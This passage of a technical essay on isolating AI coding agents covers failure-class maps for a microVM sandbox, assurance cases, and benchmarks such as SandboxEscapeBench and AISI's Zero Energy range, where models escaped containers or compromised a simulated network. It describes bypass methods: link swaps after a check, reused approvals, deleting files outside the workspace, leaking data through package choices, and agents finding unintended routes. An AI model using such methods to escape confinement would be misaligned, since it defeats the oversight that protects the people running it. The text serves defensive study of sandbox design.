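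| A trusted host program runs a file the agent wrote | Four of the findings by Cohen and colleagues | Host programs treat project files only as data | Run the editor and build tools inside the microVM | Tested for programs known to read the folder |
| An approval outlasts the thing approved | The plugin flaw reported by Help Net Security | The reviewed version is the one that runs | Run only a copy of the reviewed files that the agent cannot change | Tested with files changed after review |
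| A file name leads outside the project | The link flaw reported by ITPro | A name in the project folder refers to a file there | Check the final location before any host program uses the file | Tested for known kinds of link |
| The microVM can see too much of the host | The Cowork escape reported by The Hacker News | The guest can reach only the connected folder | Have the host share only the project folder | Tested with administrator rights in the guest |
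| A permitted service reaches further than the agent may | OpenAI's package proxy | The proxy can only deliver packages | Serve a fixed collection from a machine without internet access | Tested for internet access; Believed for the proxy's own security |
| The network filter misses some traffic | Name lookups in Docker's sandbox | The filter covers every kind of traffic | Block everything except the connection to the proxy | Tested for web traffic and name lookups |
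| The isolation software has a flaw | seL4's unverified support for virtual machines | The hypervisor can contain a hostile guest | Install updates promptly and remove unneeded virtual devices | Believed, based on the vendor's work |
| Shared hardware leaks information | VMScape | Code in the microVM cannot read data from the host's memory | Apply processor fixes and use a separate machine for sensitive projects | Open |

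The first two classes overlap. If the agent changes a file after the developer has reviewed it, and the editor then runs the new version on the host, the failure belongs in both. Recording it in both is more useful to this developer than choosing one, because a defence against either class might have stopped it. Someone counting failures would have to choose one, or the total would be too high.

The map omits leaks through the agent's choice of packages because every row requires a documented case, and the sources used here contain none. It also has no row for credential theft, because the developer keeps credentials out of the microVM.

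Suppose the developer later lets the agent use an online service through a proxy on the host that holds the key. A flaw that Docker fixed in its sandbox product on November 30, 2026 would then be relevant. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, the product kept keys outside the microVM, but a change to a third-party agent kit could make it send them to destinations the user had not approved. The cause fits the second row because an earlier approval still applied after the kit changed. That row's defence would not have helped, however, because copying reviewed project files does not control where a proxy sends a key.

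The developer would have to add a second defence to the row, such as a fixed destination for each key, and a test that changes the kit and checks that the proxy refuses a new destination. The developer should label the new part of the row Open until that test passes, even though the older test for changed files still passes.

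## What a failure-class map can establish

The label "Tested" in the example map can mean several things. The developer may have repeated one published attack and watched it fail, or may have taken away something that every attack of that kind needs. The evidence in a row can support one of four claims, listed here from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. The fix stops a known case.
2. The defence blocks a listed set of variants.
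3. The design removes a condition that the whole class depends on.
4. A proof excludes the class.

### What each claim requires

The row about file names that lead outside the project can illustrate all four claims. For a known case, the developer repeats the published attack on the old version, where it should succeed, and on the installed version, where it should fail. The result shows only whether that attack works on the installed version. Without the run on the old version, the developer couldn't tell a working fix from a mistake in the test.

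Andronchik and Lokhmakov left such replays out of their comparison of sandbox products because a replay tests one exploit, not the class it belongs to. The history of runc, a program that starts containers, supports their reasoning. Three of its flaws from 2019 and 2023 involved races in how it sets up a container's files. The fixes for those flaws may have worked, but they did not eliminate the class, and in November 2025 runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws of the same kind.

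To claim that a defence blocks a set of variants, the developer needs a written list of them and evidence that each variant works when the defence is off. For this row, the list might include links to files, links to folders, second names for the same file, names that differ only in capitalization, and links that change after the check. An attack outside the list might still succeed.

A design can stop attacks that nobody has listed if it removes a condition they all need. Every attack in this row needs a host program that follows a name the agent chose. Suppose no ordinary host program opens the shared folder, and one trusted program copies files out of it and refuses every kind of link. Then the editor never opens a name that leads elsewhere. The developer has to argue that every attack in the class needs the condition, and then inspect the running system to confirm that it is absent. The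 inspection is usually less reliable than the argument, since a forgotten backup program that reads the folder would restore the condition.

The claim now depends on the copying program. A refinement proof about that program could rule out the failure class if the proof's assumptions hold for the installed version.

This order reflects how many unforeseen attacks each claim covers, not how certain anyone can be of it. For example, an operator can be surer that a network cable is unplugged than that a kernel proof's assumptions about the hardware are true.

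### Five sandboxes and no total score

The comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov shows what careful use of a map looks like. In May 2026 they examined five products that run agents' code, three of them based on microVMs. They installed all five on one Linux server and kept the default settings. For each product they took six measurements:

- how many routes into the system code inside the sandbox can reach
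- how much the sandbox reveals about the host
- whether an operator can add further protective layers
- how many published vulnerabilities the engine has (the engine is the underlying software that does the isolating)
- how quickly fixes reach the product
- whether the engine's developers fuzz it in public

The table gives some of the results.

| Product | Engine | Routes reachable, of 14 | Leaks about the host, in 28 checks | Engine CVEs in 24 months | Engine version in the product |
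|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor (userspace kernel) | 5 | 2 | 3 | Current |
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
| Daytona | runc (container) | 11 | 10 | 4 | Current |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 12 | 1 | 2 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

Each of the 14 routes is a system call, device or special file that past exploits have used. "Reachable" means a request from inside the sandbox reached the code that handles it. An attacker would also need a flaw in the installed version of that code and a way past any barrier behind it. In a microVM, that code often belongs to the guest's own kernel, while in Daytona's containers it belongs to the host's. Microsandbox and Daytona may therefore expose their hosts to different degrees, even though both score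 11.

On arrakis, one reachable route was an interface for creating more virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov sent it three harmless queries to confirm that it was live, then stopped. They planned to notify the maintainers and describe the finding as a lead, because they had not shown that anyone could escape the sandbox.

The unreachable routes support a stronger conclusion. gVisor does not implement some of the 14 calls, so any exploit that must begin with one of them will fail, including exploits nobody has written yet.

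A small number of routes is weak evidence that those routes are free of flaws. Of the five engines, Firecracker had the tightest limit on its own requests to the host, with 55 permitted system calls. Yet both of its CVEs in the period could help an agent cross the boundary, because the flaws were in code that Firecracker needs and that the limit therefore does not block.

A map that lists only an engine's own flaws leaves out most of the published flaws in the software beneath it. In the 24 months to May 2026, the five engines had 11 CVEs between them, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. The ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the kernel is, because the kernel is far larger and any one sandbox uses only part of it.

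Fixes also take time to reach users, so a claim that a fix stops a known case has to be about the installed version. The makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released fixes on the day they disclosed each of these flaws, and gVisor's developers had released theirs months earlier. A map of engines could truthfully mark all these cases as fixed, but arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. Anyone who hosted e2b themselves with its default settings had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a potential escape. Outsiders could not tell which version e2b's own cloud service ran, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded it as opaque.

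They left libkrun's record unranked because its lack of CVEs could mean that it has no flaws, that nobody has looked for them, or that its developers fixed them without disclosing them. In general, they count an inconclusive result as neither a pass nor a fail.

Even a test that exists may provide no evidence. Cloud Hypervisor's source code included fuzzing tests for 18 components, one of which had a flaw that could allow a full escape. The project's automatic checks compiled the tests but did not run them, and an outside auditor found the flaw by hand. Each row in a map should therefore record when someone last ran the test and on which version.

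Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask four separate questions about each sandbox: how hard escape is, how much the sandbox reveals, whether an operator can add layers, and how promptly fixes arrive. They do not combine the measurements into a total score. An average would hide that Daytona received fixes promptly but leaked the most about its host, while arrakis isolated code more strongly but ran old software. Only gVisor passed on escape without reservations, and no product passed on all four questions.

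The study covers one server on one date and includes no live attacks. Some of its answers come from source code. For 16 of the 35 combinations of product and protective layer, it shows that an operator can add the layer, but not that the sandbox would still work afterwards.

### Attack tests and their controls

*Names Are Not Objects* tested an allowlist, a command sandbox and a stricter design called ZTAC against 74 attacks, all of which worked on an undefended agent. ZTAC confines the agent so that it can act only by sending requests to a separate program, the broker. The broker works out which file, program or destination a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it. A common cause of bypasses in coding agents is approving a name and then acting on whatever that name turns out to refer to.

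The attacks were scripted on the assumption that the agent was already hostile. After each one, the test checked for the actual effect, such as a stolen secret in a server's log or a changed file outside the workspace, rather than relying on the broker's report. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks, held 14 for a human to review and let 2 succeed. Both successes sent a secret to a permitted destination in a disguised form, which the design's claims don't cover.

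The 14 held attacks count as contained only if the reviewer refuses them. No reviewer responded in the tests, but someone would in daily use, and might approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did. ZTAC shows the reviewer the real file behind a misleading name, which should help, but the study did not measure how well people decide.

The paper also reports what happened when defences were removed. Without the requirement for human approval, 18 more attacks succeeded. Two defences guarded against an attack that replaced a folder with a link after the folder was checked but before it was used. Removing either defence made no difference in 10 attempts, but with both removed, the attack succeeded all 10 times. Someone who removed only one defence at a time would have concluded that neither was needed.

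The suite includes replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. ZTAC blocked seven and held three, while the allowlist alone stopped none. Each replay copies an incident's mechanism without running the affected product, so the results are evidence about ZTAC but don't show whether vendors fixed their software.

ZTAC's central rule is that every check must apply to the object the system will use. The rule is meant to remove a condition that bypasses depend on, since a misleading name should then have no effect. While building and reviewing the system, the author found eight flaws, seven of which were gaps between names and objects that the rule should have prevented. In one, the reviewer approved reading a harmless file through a link, and the agent then pointed the link at a secret and used the same approval. A sound principle therefore supports a claim about a whole class of failures only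 if the software applies it at every step. For files that other programs later run, ZTAC doesn't remove the condition. It relies on a list of known programs and the files that control them, which someone has to maintain.

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 complete workflows, partly because it stops programs from starting other programs. All the tests used one small Python project on a Mac, and the command sandbox approximated commercial ones. The paper states that the suite "cannot be complete" and that extending it kept revealing new aliases.

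Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a layered system that ends in an operating-system sandbox. Jing first predicted the sandbox's behaviour with a simple model and later ran 94 attack commands against the real thing. The results depend heavily on which attacks count:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The tool or command shell refused | 57 |
| The system refused because nobody could approve | 4 |
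| The agent itself refused | 5 |
| The command could not run in the test environment | 10 |
| The command ran without effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |
| The command took effect | 5 |

Jing counted only the 66 commands that tested the sandbox, leaving out, for example, those that the agent refused or that could not run. Five of the 66 (7.6%) took effect. Three of these deleted files inside the workspace, and a fourth was hard to interpret because the agent had created stray files. The fifth was a real escape because it deleted a decoy file outside the workspace. The sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace, but it blocked deletions there only on the drive that held the workspace.

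A map's total can look accurate even when its individual rows are wrong. Jing's model was built on the assumption that a sandbox that refuses to change a file will also refuse to delete it. Even so, the model predicted a 7.7% success rate for the larger benchmark, close to the measured 7.6%. The agreement was a coincidence. Five of the 94 commands took effect, but none of them were among the five the model had predicted.

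As a control, Jing repeated the attacks with the sandbox off. Of the 88 commands with valid results in both conditions, 45 were refused with the sandbox on and executed with it off, and none showed the reverse. The other 43 had the same outcome in both conditions, so they provide no evidence that the sandbox works.

Some failures in such tests look like successful defenses. In Jing's system, a programming error made two kinds of request fail every time, which at first looked like strict security. In an early run of the sandbox tests, some attacks never reached the agent. Testers can catch both mistakes by including legitimate requests that should succeed.

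These results would improve the tests in the example map. For the row about what the microVM can see, the developer should separately test reading, creating, changing and deleting files outside the project folder, on every drive, and confirm that the same actions work inside the folder.

### Confidence as the removal of doubts

A table of test results does not establish how much confidence the developer should have in the whole sandbox. To assess that, safety engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about a system to its evidence and state their assumptions. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposes measuring confidence in such a case by how many of the listed reasons for doubt the evidence has removed. If it has removed *i* of *n* doubts, the confidence is written *i*|*n* and read "*i* out of *n*". Under this approach,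 a successful test counts only if it removes a particular doubt.

They distinguish three kinds of doubt, which the map's row about misleading file names can illustrate. A *rebutting* doubt is a possible counterexample, such as a link that gets past the check. An *undermining* doubt is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the possibility that the developer tested a different version. An *undercutting* doubt is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is sound, such as the possibility that the tests would have passed with the check turned off.

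The developer might list six doubts for this row:

| Doubt | Status |
|---|---|
| A link to a file gets past the check | Removed by a test |
| A link to a folder gets past the check | Removed by a test |
| The agent changes a link after the check | Removed, because the host uses a copy that the agent cannot change |
| The tests ran on a different version | Removed by the recorded version number |
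| The tests would have passed without the check | Removed by a run with the check turned off |
| The tests omit some kinds of link | Remains |

Confidence in the row is then 5|6, meaning that five of its six doubts have been removed. This is not a probability of five in six, because the developer could split the first doubt into ten smaller ones, remove them all and reach 14|15 without making the sandbox any safer. Goodenough and colleagues consider the total less interesting than the doubts that remain, because those show where more work might help. In their example, the markings on a medical device's keypad, the result was 4|6. The two remaining doubts were whether the people who tested the keypad were typical and whether the conditions in which they used it were typical.

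The list may be incomplete, in which case even *n*|*n* proves little. Goodenough and colleagues include this objection in their method. Their keypad case relies on the rule that a design is safe if designers have dealt with every identified error, and it records the doubt that designers have not identified every error. They concede that people can always raise further doubts, which they say disturbs most newcomers to the method, but they reply that every safety case is open to revision anyway. At some point people decide that they have resolved enough doubts, and the method makes that decision visible to reviewers.

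The reply answers the objection that the method hides its gaps, but it doesn't help anyone judge how likely a missing doubt is or how much harm it could do. Only the sixth doubt in the table remains, but it could easily matter more than the other five together.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional assurance case as a positive argument, which builds from evidence and assumptions up to the main claim. It treats eliminative argument as a contrary approach, but also records doubts within a positive case. A developer could combine the two by arguing from the design that a failure class cannot occur and listing the doubts about each step. *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (Software Engineering Institute, 2015) places a proof inside an eliminative argument, where a reviewer can still question the evidence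 and inferences around it.

### Public vulnerabilities in Common Criteria evaluations

Formal product evaluations already use something close to a failure-class map. Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate security products. The vendor first specifies in writing the product version, configuration, threats and assumptions. At the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, evaluators search public sources for flaws that might affect the product, then attack the product to see whether any can be exploited. At higher levels, they also look for new flaws by studying the design and, at the upper levels, the source code.

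A successful evaluation establishes that the product, in the evaluated configuration, resisted attackers of a stated strength, not that it has no vulnerabilities. Evaluators rate that strength by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack would take. If they find a flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit, they record it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

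The example map has no such rating. The developer assumes that the agent can make as many attempts as a session allows, but doesn't say how skilled it is. This omission matters most for the isolation software, because the tests cannot cover everything and the protection depends partly on new flaws being hard to find. Ratings based on time and expertise also need care when the attacker is an AI agent, because many copies can work at once.

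The public search, like any map of documented cases, misses flaws that nobody has published. Evaluators searching for libkrun CVEs in May 2026 would have found none to try. The higher levels exist partly because evaluators who analyse the design do not depend on what others have published.

### A bounded claim for the microVM example

The developer can now write down what the evidence supports. Suppose the current setup is called build 12. The claim might read as follows:

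> Build 12 prevents the agent from reading or changing host files outside the project folder, running code on the host before the developer has reviewed it, and contacting any machine except the package proxy. This claim covers only the failure classes and degrees of protection in the table below. It applies to the releases of the host kernel, hypervisor, virtual machine monitor, folder-sharing program, guest kernel, review tools and package proxy recorded for build 12 on December 1, 2026. The host shares only the project folder, and the editor and build tools run inside the microVM. No credentials enter the microVM, which can connect only to the proxy. The proxy serves a fixed collection of packages from a machine without internet access. The host runs project code only from a reviewed copy that the agent cannot change. The claim assumes that the agent has administrator rights inside the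 microVM, knows all published attacks and can make as many attempts as the session allows. It also assumes that the developer is honest and that the processor, host kernel and hypervisor work as specified. It does not cover undiscovered flaws in the isolation software, leaks through shared hardware or the choice of packages, or harmful code that the developer approves. The developer repeats the relevant tests after any change to a version or setting, after any report of a flaw in a listed component or of a new failure class, and in any case by March 1, 2027.

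| Failure class | What build 12 does | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The microVM can see too much of the host | Removes the condition | Assumes that the sharing program has no flaw |
| A permitted service reaches further than the agent may | Removes the condition for internet access | Does not cover tampering with the proxy itself |
| A trusted host program runs a file the agent wrote | Blocks listed variants | Covers programs known to read the folder |
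| An approval outlasts the thing approved | Blocks listed variants | Covers files changed after review |
| A file name leads outside the project | Blocks listed variants | Covers known kinds of link |
| The network filter misses some traffic | Blocks listed variants | Covers web traffic and name lookups |
| The isolation software has a flaw | Stops known cases | Covers published flaws with fixes installed |
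| Shared hardware leaks information | No claim | Excluded |

No row amounts to a proof. The row for the isolation software supports only the weakest claim, and all the other rows depend on it. The developer could strengthen that row by choosing an engine with a proof or a long record of public fuzzing, but none of the three microVM engines in the comparison had continuous public fuzzing.

The version and settings belong in the claim because the same flaw can have different effects in different installations. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747*, one of the two Firecracker flaws can generally let an administrator inside the microVM crash the virtual machine monitor. It may also allow code to run on the host, but only under certain conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. A developer who replaced the guest kernel could therefore make an escape possible without changing Firecracker.

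Two reports from 2026 show how the conditions for review would work. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. In one configuration, the program that shared files with the guest ran on the host with full privileges and no sandbox, and an administrator inside the guest could use it to take over the host. A developer reading this entry would check whether build 12 used the same program in the same way. If it did, the claim about the microVM's view of the host would not hold until the developer installed the fix and repeated the tests.

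The other flaw was in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Linux Pro Magazine (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers escape from a virtual machine. If build 12's host had the flaw, the assumption that the host kernel works as specified would be false, and the claim would no longer show that the developer's computer is protected. The developer should stop running agents in the sandbox until a fixed kernel is installed, and then record the result as build 13.

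## Where a failure-class map falls short of proof

The claim for build 12 covers only the failure classes in its table. Suppose the developer deleted that limit and claimed that the agent has no way at all to reach other host files, run unreviewed code on the host or contact another machine. The argument would then need two premises:

1. Under the stated assumptions, no bypass in a listed class succeeds.
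2. Under the same assumptions, every possible bypass belongs to a listed class.

The developer's tests give some support to the first premise but none to the second, the *completeness premise*, which can be false even if every row of the table is correct.

### Why documented cases cannot supply the premise

A documented bypass that fits none of the eight rows shows that the list is incomplete, but one that fits doesn't establish that the next one will. Even a thousand documented bypasses that all fit would show only that people usually find bypasses of those kinds, perhaps because those are the kinds they look for.

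The premise could come from the sandbox's design instead. Suppose the developer can show that build 12's agent can affect the outside world only through the shared folder, the connection to the proxy, the virtual machine software or the physical hardware. Any bypass must then use at least one of these four routes, so a map with those headings covers every bypass. The claim that no other route exists is the same kind of assumption as effect exclusivity in Moon and Varshney's proof. It needs its own evidence, because a forgotten feature that shares the clipboard with the host would add a fifth route.

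Even if the four headings cover every bypass, each is too broad to test exhaustively. The claim "Nothing harmful passes through the shared folder" covers every possible misuse of the folder, but the developer has tested only the known ones. A listed class could therefore still contain an unknown bypass.

### Herley on claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives a general reason why observation cannot prove that a setup will never suffer a forbidden effect. A single escape would disprove the claim, and one may still come even after a year without any. Herley calls the set of setups that will never suffer such an effect *untestable*, meaning that nobody can ever observe that a setup belongs to it.

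Now let *G* be the set of setups that pass every test on a map. Anyone can check whether a setup is in *G*, but claims about how *G* relates to *Y* are harder to check:

- *Passing the map is sufficient for security* (*G* ⊆ *Y*). One escape from a setup that passes every test refutes this.
- *Passing the map is necessary for security* (*Y* ⊆ *G*). To refute this, someone would have to find a setup that fails a test but will never suffer a forbidden effect. Nobody can observe that, so no evidence can refute the claim.

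The claim that a map is complete can be refuted, though no amount of safe use can confirm it. The opposite claim, that every sandbox has a bypass, is in a weaker position. Even if a sandbox has held for ten years, someone may still find a bypass, so its record does not refute the claim.

A proof can show that a forbidden effect cannot happen, but only by assuming that the attacker cannot do certain things. If such an assumption is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the error. Herley points out that assumptions about what an attacker *can* do have no such check. If the developer assumes that an agent could exploit some weakness and no agent ever does, the assumption may still be right.

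Because of this asymmetry, a new attack is a reason to add a row to a map, but no observation is a decisive reason to remove one. Herley compares an unused defence to a ship's lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) concludes that organisations face constant pressure to add controls and have trouble removing them. It also mistakenly calls Herley's set undecidable, though Herley's argument is about what people can observe, not what algorithms can compute.

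Rules that each make sense can become impossible to follow together. In an example Herley cites, a user gives each of 100 accounts a different password with 40 bits of randomness. The user then has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If the measure makes no difference under those conditions, the claim that it helps is false. The tests of ZTAC met this standard by removing defences and rerunning the attacks.

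### Two replies

In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) accepts that no security claim is final but argues that progress is still possible. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net, which is useful even though some fish will always slip through. When someone finds an attack that a method missed, the developers should repair both the system and the method, then look for the next attack. For a failure-class map, this means that a new bypass should lead to a new test as well as a patch.

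Böhme also argues that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. That is a sensible rule for planning, but the nine reasons Böhme gives, such as wrong assumptions and properties that nobody thought to require, show only that nobody can rule flaws out. They don't show that a flaw exists, particularly in a small component such as a proxy that serves a fixed set of packages.

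In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym reject falsification as the standard for security research. They were responding to *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, in which Herley and van Oorschot criticised the field for relying on unfalsifiable claims. Spring and colleagues reply that philosophers of science have largely moved on from that standard. Scientists also learn from case studies, natural experiments and explanations of how things work. Meteorology is a science, for example, even though meteorologists cannot create hurricanes to experiment on.

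This is a good defence of failure-class maps as evidence. A developer who understands how a class of attack works can reasonably expect that removing something the attack needs will stop future versions too. But the completeness premise covers every possible attack, including those nobody has explained yet, so explaining the known ones cannot establish it.

### A benchmark built from documented classes

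*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether agents can break out of containers. Its 18 tasks are based on documented failure classes, and each has a deliberate weakness and a known way to exploit it. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the settings and software that run a single container, and six the host's kernel.

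The researchers rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. An expert could solve the easiest in under ten minutes, while the hardest would take one to two hours. There were six tasks at levels 1 and 2, seven at level 3, and five at levels 4 and 5.

The agent starts with a command shell inside a container. It is told to escape, but not which weakness the container has. To succeed, it must read a secret from a file outside the container but inside a surrounding virtual machine, which confines an agent that escapes and so protects the researchers' own computers. Each of the first models had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

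The larger models did well at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved all 18 tasks at least once. An operator who had taken the earlier failures as evidence that the hardest weaknesses were beyond the reach of agents would have been wrong.

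Mythos Preview had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier models. The researchers had already found that success rates rose with the token limit, so the higher limit probably explains some of the improvement. It does not explain all of Mythos Preview's lead over other new models, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit and failed 30 to 32 attempts each, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview.

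The paper gives two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%, which appear to measure different things. The first is the share of attempts that succeeded, and fits 44 successes in 90 attempts. The second is probably the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, since 10 of 18 is 56%. On that reading, the comparable figures are 10 tasks solved by Opus 4.5 and 18 by Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also made five attempts at each task, its 14 failures would mean that about 84% of its attempts succeeded.

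While building the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. In two cases, agents used default login details that still worked on the virtual machine. In the other two, agents exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed these routes and checked records of successful escapes for other unintended routes.

These specialists in confinement had tried to give each task exactly one way out. They learned of the other routes because agents used them and someone checked how the agents had succeeded. The weaknesses were familiar, since default passwords and outdated kernels appear on many lists. So a list of a particular system's weaknesses can be incomplete even when every *kind* of weakness is well known.

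The benchmark also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of a strong defence. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it had stopped trying before it ran out of tokens. Repeated failures can also be due to chance. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about one time in six.

### An unlisted class

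Some failures belong to a class that nobody had thought to forbid. Böhme describes a picture-cropping tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that the tool marked part of a picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so someone who had cropped out a credit card number might still have shared it. Until then, few testers would have thought to check whether cropping a picture removed the data.

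Maps of agent failures have had similar omissions. Microsoft, for example, later added seven categories to its own map. One paper in Rashidi's survey measured how often agents take harmless actions that nobody asked for, and found rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the survey's papers on access control addresses this behaviour.

Agents can also find routes that a system's builders did not know about. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network (not a sandbox) in which an agent has to gain control of a protected research system. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

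AISI's earlier test networks contained a deliberate route for attackers, but Zero Energy had none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

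The conditions favoured the agents. The network had automatic protection software but no active defenders, human or AI. The models' safeguards were off, and so was a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of those services. The results therefore don't show how a well-monitored company would fare.

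A careful design and an outside review can still miss a usable route. The router mistake supports this, because AISI had not intended that weakness. It was a familiar kind of mistake, so it is better evidence of unlisted routes than of new failure classes. Other steps may have been more novel. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying the models carried out "original and experimental security research".

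### A new member of a listed class

A map can include the right class and still miss some of its members. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), the study of GitHub denylists that Rashidi's survey covers, used a language model to propose commands that might have the same effect as the forbidden ones, then tried them in a sandbox. At least 69% of the denylists were fragile, meaning they blocked one way of causing an effect and left another open.

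The lists were incomplete mainly because the people who wrote them overlooked less familiar commands and deliberately permitted some that have many harmless uses. A developer who tested such a list using only the commands on it would see every test pass and might mark the whole class as blocked.

The study covers only operations on files, and a denylist is one of the weakest defences. If the developer keeps a secret file out of the microVM, it doesn't matter which command the agent uses to look for it. But in four of the eight rows for build 12, the build is claimed only to block listed variants, so it has the same weakness there as a denylist. Papers on stronger defences have rarely tested for this weakness. Rashidi found that none of the survey's papers on isolation had retested its own defence against bypasses like these.

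### Permitted steps that combine

Each row of a map usually covers one step, such as opening a file or a network connection, but several permitted steps can together produce a result that the policy forbids. For example, an agent that may both read the project's files and request packages can leak what it reads through its choice of packages. The claim for build 12 excludes this leak. OpenAI's agents combined permissions in a similar way in July 2026 when they turned a package proxy into a message board.

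Defences can also fail in combination. Böhme cites an attack on programs written partly in C and partly in Rust, where each part had a protection suited to its language. The attackers corrupted memory through the C part and took control of the program through the Rust part. In SandboxEscapeBench, one unintended route combined a kernel flaw with a privilege that the researchers had granted because the intended solution needed it.

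Testing every sequence of actions soon becomes impractical. Ten permitted actions make 100 possible two-step sequences and 10,000 four-step sequences. A refinement proof avoids this problem because it covers every sequence at once.

A developer without a proof can test for the forbidden result rather than for particular steps. For example, the developer could record all traffic at the edge of the network and check after each session that it all went to the proxy. This would catch any combination of steps that contacts another machine directly, even one nobody had thought of, but only after the fact. It would miss data hidden in permitted requests.

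### A change of version or settings

According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), every security claim has a lifetime, because it holds only for a particular system and attacker model. SandboxEscapeBench shows how a change of version can introduce a weakness. The researchers chose old kernels because each contained the flaw they wanted to test, but two of them also contained another flaw that gave agents an unintended way out.

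A fix can also make a row look more secure than it is. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, fixed in version 1.0.111, that could let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Another flaw, which Anthropic fixed only in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including secret keys, before the user had agreed. After the first fix, a developer might have wrongly recorded that projects can do nothing until the user trusts them.

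The agent's model is another part of the system that changes. SandboxEscapeBench gave Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview the same 18 tasks, and Zero Energy did not have to change for GPT-6 Astra to succeed where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The claim for build 12 records the versions of the kernel, the hypervisor and several other components, but not of the model. The developer should add the model's version and repeat the tests when the model changes. Engadget reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

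### A class too broad to test

A catch-all class, such as RISOS's "exploitable logic error", covers almost every flaw, but no particular observation would show that a sandbox had blocked every flaw in the class. Herley similarly objects to the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because, if an attack fails, someone can always say the attacker was not motivated enough.

A developer can test a broad failure class only by replacing it with specific checks, and an agent may cause the forbidden effect without failing any of them. Böhme discusses the rule that a program's running time must not reveal its secrets. Designers can turn this rule into checks for particular processor features known to leak secrets, but each check covers only some of the ways a secret can affect running time, and new processors may add others.

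The row for the isolation software in build 12 has this problem because it covers every possible flaw in the hypervisor. The developer could honestly claim to stop only the published ones.

### Why closing known classes still helps

Defenders of a failure-class map can reply that even an incomplete map is useful. Most recorded failures repeat known classes, so an operator who closes those classes reduces the risk even if others remain. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* offers some support, reporting that every successful breakout in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench used an already disclosed vulnerability.

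That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers built the tasks from disclosed vulnerabilities and the agents didn't need to look for new ones. The unintended routes are better evidence, because when agents departed from the researchers' plan, they used default passwords and old kernel flaws.

The NCSC's response to Zero Energy fits the defenders' reply too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency advised organisations to remove internet access that systems do not need, deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

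The protection this gives depends on how many times an agent tries. Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 9.5% chance of succeeding through a known class and a 0.5% chance through an unlisted route. The table shows the chance of at least one bypass.

| Attempts | Known classes open | Known classes closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 4.9% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
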